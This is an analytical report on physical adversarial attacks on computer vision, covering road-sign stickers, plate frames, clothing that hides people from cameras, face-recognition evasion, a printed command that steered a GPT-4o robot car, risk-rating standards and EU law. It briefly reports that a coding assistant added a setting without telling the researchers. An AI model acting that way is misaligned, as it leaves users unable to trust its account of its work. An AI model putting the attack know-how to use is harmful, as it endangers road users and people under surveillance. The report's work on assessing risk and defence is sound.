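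Knocking a sign over can replace only a hiding attack, because removing a sign cannot make a car brake on an open road. In tests on production cars, hiding attacks rarely worked and false signs nearly always did, so the sceptical argument is strongest for the attack that works worst on real cars. An attacker could still put up a copy of a genuine stop sign, but human drivers would see it and might report it.

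### Attackers who guess

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, examined what attackers do in practice. Most computed patterns depend on gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would change the model's score. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

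They then obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

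Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by the number of attempts, which leaves out the attacker's working hours. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted labour.

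This evidence comes from email and websites, where somebody can easily send thousands of variations and see which get through. A burglar at a warehouse fence gets one attempt, which makes guessing less attractive and gives the burglar more reason to prepare a pattern in advance, but leaves no way to check that the pattern works. Apruzzese and colleagues admitted that they could not prove the claim in their title, because nobody can easily tell from a strange input whether its maker computed it. Researchers still rely on the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it for software that detects network intrusions, where attackers can make simple changes without any knowledge of the model.

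### When hardening a model is worth the loss

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned the sceptical case into arithmetic. They compared an ordinary model, which every attack fools, with a hardened one, which handles attacked inputs as well as any others but makes more ordinary mistakes. Their comparison implies that the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

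$$z=\frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}$$

Here *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, and *r* is the cost of an error caused by an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. In their example, the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate, 1 per cent of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same. The hardened model is then worth having only if it is at least 94.05 per cent accurate.

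The case for hardening looks weaker for road-sign recognition. Suppose one sign in a million carries an adversarial pattern, and missing it is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary error. The maker should then give up no more than about 0.095 percentage points of accuracy for a defence. The certified defence PatchCleanser lowered accuracy by about one point. To justify that loss, missing an attacked sign would have to be more than 10,000 times as harmful as an ordinary error, before counting the extra computation.

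The conclusion is the opposite for number plates. British politicians estimated that up to one vehicle in fifteen carries an illegally modified plate. If all of those were attacks on the camera, the formula would justify giving up as much as six points of accuracy, even with equal costs. But hardening the software would do little against ghost plates, because the infrared picture does not contain the number. A different camera would help more, which fits Raff and colleagues' broader advice to look for fixes outside the model.

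The formula treats attacks as random, but an attacker chooses the time and place. It also counts only the costs that the company chooses to include, so a car maker that leaves out pedestrians' injuries will get a low *r*.

### What a pattern offers that a hammer does not

Gilmer and colleagues conceded that an attacker gains something from a change that people don't notice. Such a change is easier to deny and may last longer before somebody removes it.

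How long a sign stays missing or stickered can matter a great deal. Suppose 2,000 cars a day use a junction, and 100 of them are of a model that a set of stickers can fool. If the road authority replaces a fallen sign within a day, 2,000 cars pass the junction without one. If nobody recognises the stickers for two months, 6,000 vulnerable cars pass them. However, a fallen sign also misleads human drivers, whereas a driver who is watching the road can still read a stickered one. Until many cars drive without supervision, knocking a sign down is still more effective than putting stickers on it for somebody who simply wants to cause a crash.

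Another reply is that one design can serve many places and many cars. This saves design work, but somebody still has to visit each sign, as they would with a hammer. The evidence that one design fools many cars is also weak. Wang and colleagues tested four cars, and their only two successes were on the same one. The successful test of false signs used a different pattern for each of its two cars, so it could not show whether either pattern worked on both. The case is stronger for stripes that mislead stereo cameras.

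Thousands of British drivers use ghost plates instead of tape, which a passing police officer would see. This is the best support for the replies because it shows clear demand for markings that affect only the machine, though drivers have so far met that demand without computing any patterns.

### Cones, tyres and a hijacked camera

In July 2023 activists from a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel found that a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless taxi would stop it. The car put on its hazard lights and waited until somebody took the cone off. The group did this to taxis from Waymo and Cruise, the two companies then running driverless cars in the city, to protest against their expansion. It shared videos to encourage others. The protesters wanted people to notice, so a cone, which takes no skill to use and is easy to notice, suited them better than a computed pattern would have.

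Satellite pictures from 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. A NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably there to protect the aircraft from drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres make it hard for image-matching software to recognise an aircraft. If she was right, this is the clearest known case of somebody using a cheap physical object to mislead computer vision in a war. Neither official gave evidence of how well the tyres worked, and nobody suggested that the Russians had calculated how to arrange them.

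The closest thing to a major crime of this kind is a Chinese tax fraud that began in 2018. Two people bought photographs of faces, turned them into moving video and fed the video to a government face check through modified phones. They used the accounts to issue false invoices worth about $77 million. The false faces passed the check, but the criminals didn't need a printed marking because they replaced the camera's picture after capture.

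No published accident report, prosecution or press investigation appears to link a crash or a crime to a computed pattern in the physical world. But people have long misused plain markings on number plates, and Florida and other jurisdictions have passed laws against this practice.

How much the empty record proves depends on whether anyone would recognise a case. If investigators recognise and publish a share *q* of incidents, the probability that *N* incidents all stay unknown is

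$$P=(1-q)^{N}$$

If *q* is 5 per cent, the chance that every incident stays hidden is 36 per cent for twenty incidents and less than 1 per cent for a hundred. On that assumption, a handful of unrecognised cases is quite possible and hundreds are very unlikely. The right value of *q* depends on the kind of attack. When a car brakes hard for a false sign, the driver will complain and there may be a video of the sign. If a burglar's patterned shirt keeps an alarm from sounding, the owner may blame a poor camera.

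### How experts and officials ranked it

In *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), a study by Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues at University College London, 31 people from universities, government, police and industry ranked 20 possible crimes by harm to victims, profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. Fake audio and video of real people ranked highest, and disrupting systems that AI controls also ranked high. Tricking face recognition was in the middle group, and evading detection by AI was in the lowest.

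None of these categories matches a printed marking exactly. Disrupting AI-controlled systems includes attacks on power grids, and evading detection includes hiding illegal images from online filters. "Driverless vehicles as weapons", another crime in the top group, means using the car itself to attack people. The exercise gives a fair idea of what informed people feared in 2020, but it doesn't show that experts rated stickers on signs as a high risk.

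The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's research service examined the security of AI in self-driving cars in *Cybersecurity challenges in the uptake of artificial intelligence in autonomous driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021). In a 2023 conference paper, *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, two of the report's contributors, Hamon and Junklewitz, examined how feasible one of its threats was. They took a published method for making sign stickers and asked whether a competent team could repeat it, and whether the stickers would work outside the original test conditions.

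Researchers who reproduced a published sticker attack had full access to a public sign classifier and its training pictures. They chose the attack because it was better documented than its rivals, but the published description left out settings and the published code needed repairs. Their version had a success rate of 75.37 per cent over simulated views, compared with 77.53 per cent for the original. On a different but equally reasonable set of simulated views, the rate fell to 54.97 per cent. A further test combined slight misplacement, colour shifts, changed lighting and a changed viewpoint, and the rate fell from 70 per cent to between 7 and 18 per cent.

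The team also put printed patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The patches worked fairly well under different lighting, but a small change in the camera's angle could decide whether an attack succeeded. The team concluded that experts with limited time could not establish a stable way of making working patches, and that using them on a real road would take heavy investment. They thought this should lower the threat rating, especially since an attacker might get a similar effect by altering the sign at random.

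Hamon and Junklewitz added that an attack on a whole fleet of vehicles would substantially change their judgement. But the fleet attack in their scenario involves hacking the cars or the maker's update servers and altering pictures digitally, so it does not show that stickers could affect a whole fleet. An intruder with that much access could also do worse things than change a sign. The study covered only one method, and its success rates come from a classifier tested on its own.

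People often cite two American reference works as official recognition of the threat. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), which sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities and describes the known defences. It gives engineers a common vocabulary but does not estimate how often these attacks happen. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems that includes case studies, among them the Chinese tax fraud. Raff and colleagues reviewed ATLAS cases and found that academics had staged some of them without malice. An attack's inclusion in ATLAS therefore shows that somebody has carried it out, perhaps only as a demonstration.

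### Counting the effort once or every time

Car makers have to turn such evidence into a rating. Their main cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, offers a points system called *attack potential*, borrowed from the certification of security products. Analysts give an attack more points the more time, skill, inside knowledge, access to the target and equipment it requires. On the standard's example scale, an attack with fewer than 14 points is rated highly feasible, and one with 25 or more is rated very unlikely to be feasible.

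*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) collects criticisms of this approach. Greiner and colleagues found that analysts get inconsistent results, partly because they interpret the points for access very differently. Schröder and Breier studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that no single number can express the attacker's effort. People who certify smart cards, such as the chips in bank cards, rate the work of inventing an attack separately from the work of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not.

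That distinction matters for computed patterns because designing one takes most of the effort and copying it takes almost none. The table applies the points to a hidden stop sign. The choices are illustrative, and an analyst could defend others.

| Factor | Knock the sign over | Design a pattern in six months | Design one in a month with AI help | Put up a copy of a working pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
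| Time | 0 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Skill | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Inside knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 28 | 12 | 1 |

The attack will get the lowest feasibility rating if an analyst scores the work of inventing the pattern, and the highest, the same as knocking the sign over, if the analyst scores the work of copying it. Each rating would be correct for that kind of attacker. The scoring also leaves out reliability. A fallen sign is missing for every car, while a copied pattern may have no effect on most of them.

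### What coding assistants change

The fourth column depends on how much work an AI assistant can save. Kalidasu and Ganapathy set out to test whether such assistants help attackers with little money or technical knowledge. They developed their number-plate frame with ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, using general requests. The assistants also suggested the two refinements that the researchers present as their contributions, though both were already established in computer vision. One assistant added a setting without telling the researchers. The human work included collecting 300 photographs, which one person labelled within several hours, and having the frame printed.

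Hamon and Junklewitz spent much of their time rewriting and repairing code. Coding assistants remove that obstacle, one of the main ones they reported, so their conclusion about the effort needed is partly out of date. The assistants available in December 2026 are also far more capable than those Kalidasu and Ganapathy used.

An assistant also cannot check how a print looks to a camera it has no access to, and the finished frame still backfired under a camera flash. The researchers knew what to ask for, and their study did not compare them with beginners or with people working without assistants, so it shows that the software can write such code but not how much skill it replaces.

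AI assistants make computed patterns easier to produce, but an attacker can still use tape or a hammer as easily as before. Assistants therefore weaken the sceptical argument that attackers would choose plain methods mainly where those methods work badly, as with false signs that drivers ignore or clothes that hide a person from an alarm.

### What the law asks of makers

In the EU, an approval authority must confirm that a car meets safety and environmental rules before it goes on sale, according to *AI Act and the Auto Sector*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Those rules include UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, which has covered new types of car since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must run a system for managing cyber risks, assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle, watch for attacks on cars in use, and report to the authority at least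 once a year.

The regulation sets no pass mark for resisting printed patterns. A maker can give a sticker attack low priority if its analysts rate the attack as very hard, and that rating may depend on which attacker they assumed. The authority can question the assessment, but it has no standard sticker test to check it against.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. It lists measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The duty applies "where appropriate" and in proportion to the risk. A separate paragraph covers errors and faults that arise without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also distinguishes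 deliberate from natural disturbances. A maker would therefore consider a computed patch under one paragraph and a muddy lens under the other, even though the same improvement might help with both.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Their start dates now depend on the product.

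| Product | What applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition that searches for people at a distance | Article 15 directly | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Article 15 directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Robots and other machinery | Equivalent requirements, added to machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | EU must take the requirements into account in future car rules | 27 July 2026 |

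A camera system already on the market before the Article 15 duties apply to it is exempt from them unless the maker significantly changes its design. The European Union set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so a police force could run a face recognition system with no Article 15 duty until then.

Most sticker research is about cars, which Article 15 reaches only through rules that the EU has yet to write. The Act's high-risk list does not include plate readers, where the confirmed misuse is, detectors that only sense whether a person is in a yard, or door systems that only verify a person's claimed identity. These products still come under the EU's general law on the cybersecurity of digital products, most of which applies from December 2027. High-risk systems that meet that law's cybersecurity requirements will also count as meeting those of Article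 15.

### The seven routes compared

The table lists the evidence on each route alongside the easier methods. Its entries on harm are judgements about what could plausibly happen, and "none" under misuse means no published case is known.

| Route | Attacker's knowledge and cost | Best test on a real product | Easier substitute | Worst plausible harm | Confirmed misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sign | No inside knowledge; expert design, cheap printing | Two production cars displayed it in 97% of passes | A copy of a real sign | Rear-end crash after needless braking | None |
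| Hidden sign | No inside knowledge, but patterns seldom transfer to real cars | Worked in 2 of 30 combinations on four cars | Knocking the sign over or covering it | Fatal crash at a junction | None with computed patterns; ordinary vandalism only |
| Depth | Simple repeating patterns; no machine learning | A commercial stereo camera placed an obstacle up to 20 metres too far away | Putting a real obstacle in the road | Collision with a vehicle that seems farther off | None |
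| Printed command | Access to the model's answers; one printed sign | No car or drone on sale tested; GPT-4o steering a small robot car gave the attacker's answer up to 92.5% of the time | Blocking the machine's path | Drone landing on people | None |
| Hidden person | A public detector, or a ready-made garment for up to $770 | One home camera sent no alert for one reviewer in two brands' clothes | Approaching out of view or covering the lens | Break-in at an unguarded site | None |
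| Face | A public model; cheap printing or a phone screen | A commercial camera failed to identify people in 56% of attempts | A mask to avoid recognition; a stolen pass to get in | Intruder admitted, or an innocent person accused | None with printed patterns; tax fraud with substituted video |
| Plate | Film or tape needs no knowledge; a computed frame needs the reader's model and under $100 | No computed frame tested on a commercial reader; film defeats infrared police cameras | Film, tape or a cloned plate | Serious crime that police cannot trace, or an armed stop of an innocent driver | Widespread with film and covers; none with computed patterns |
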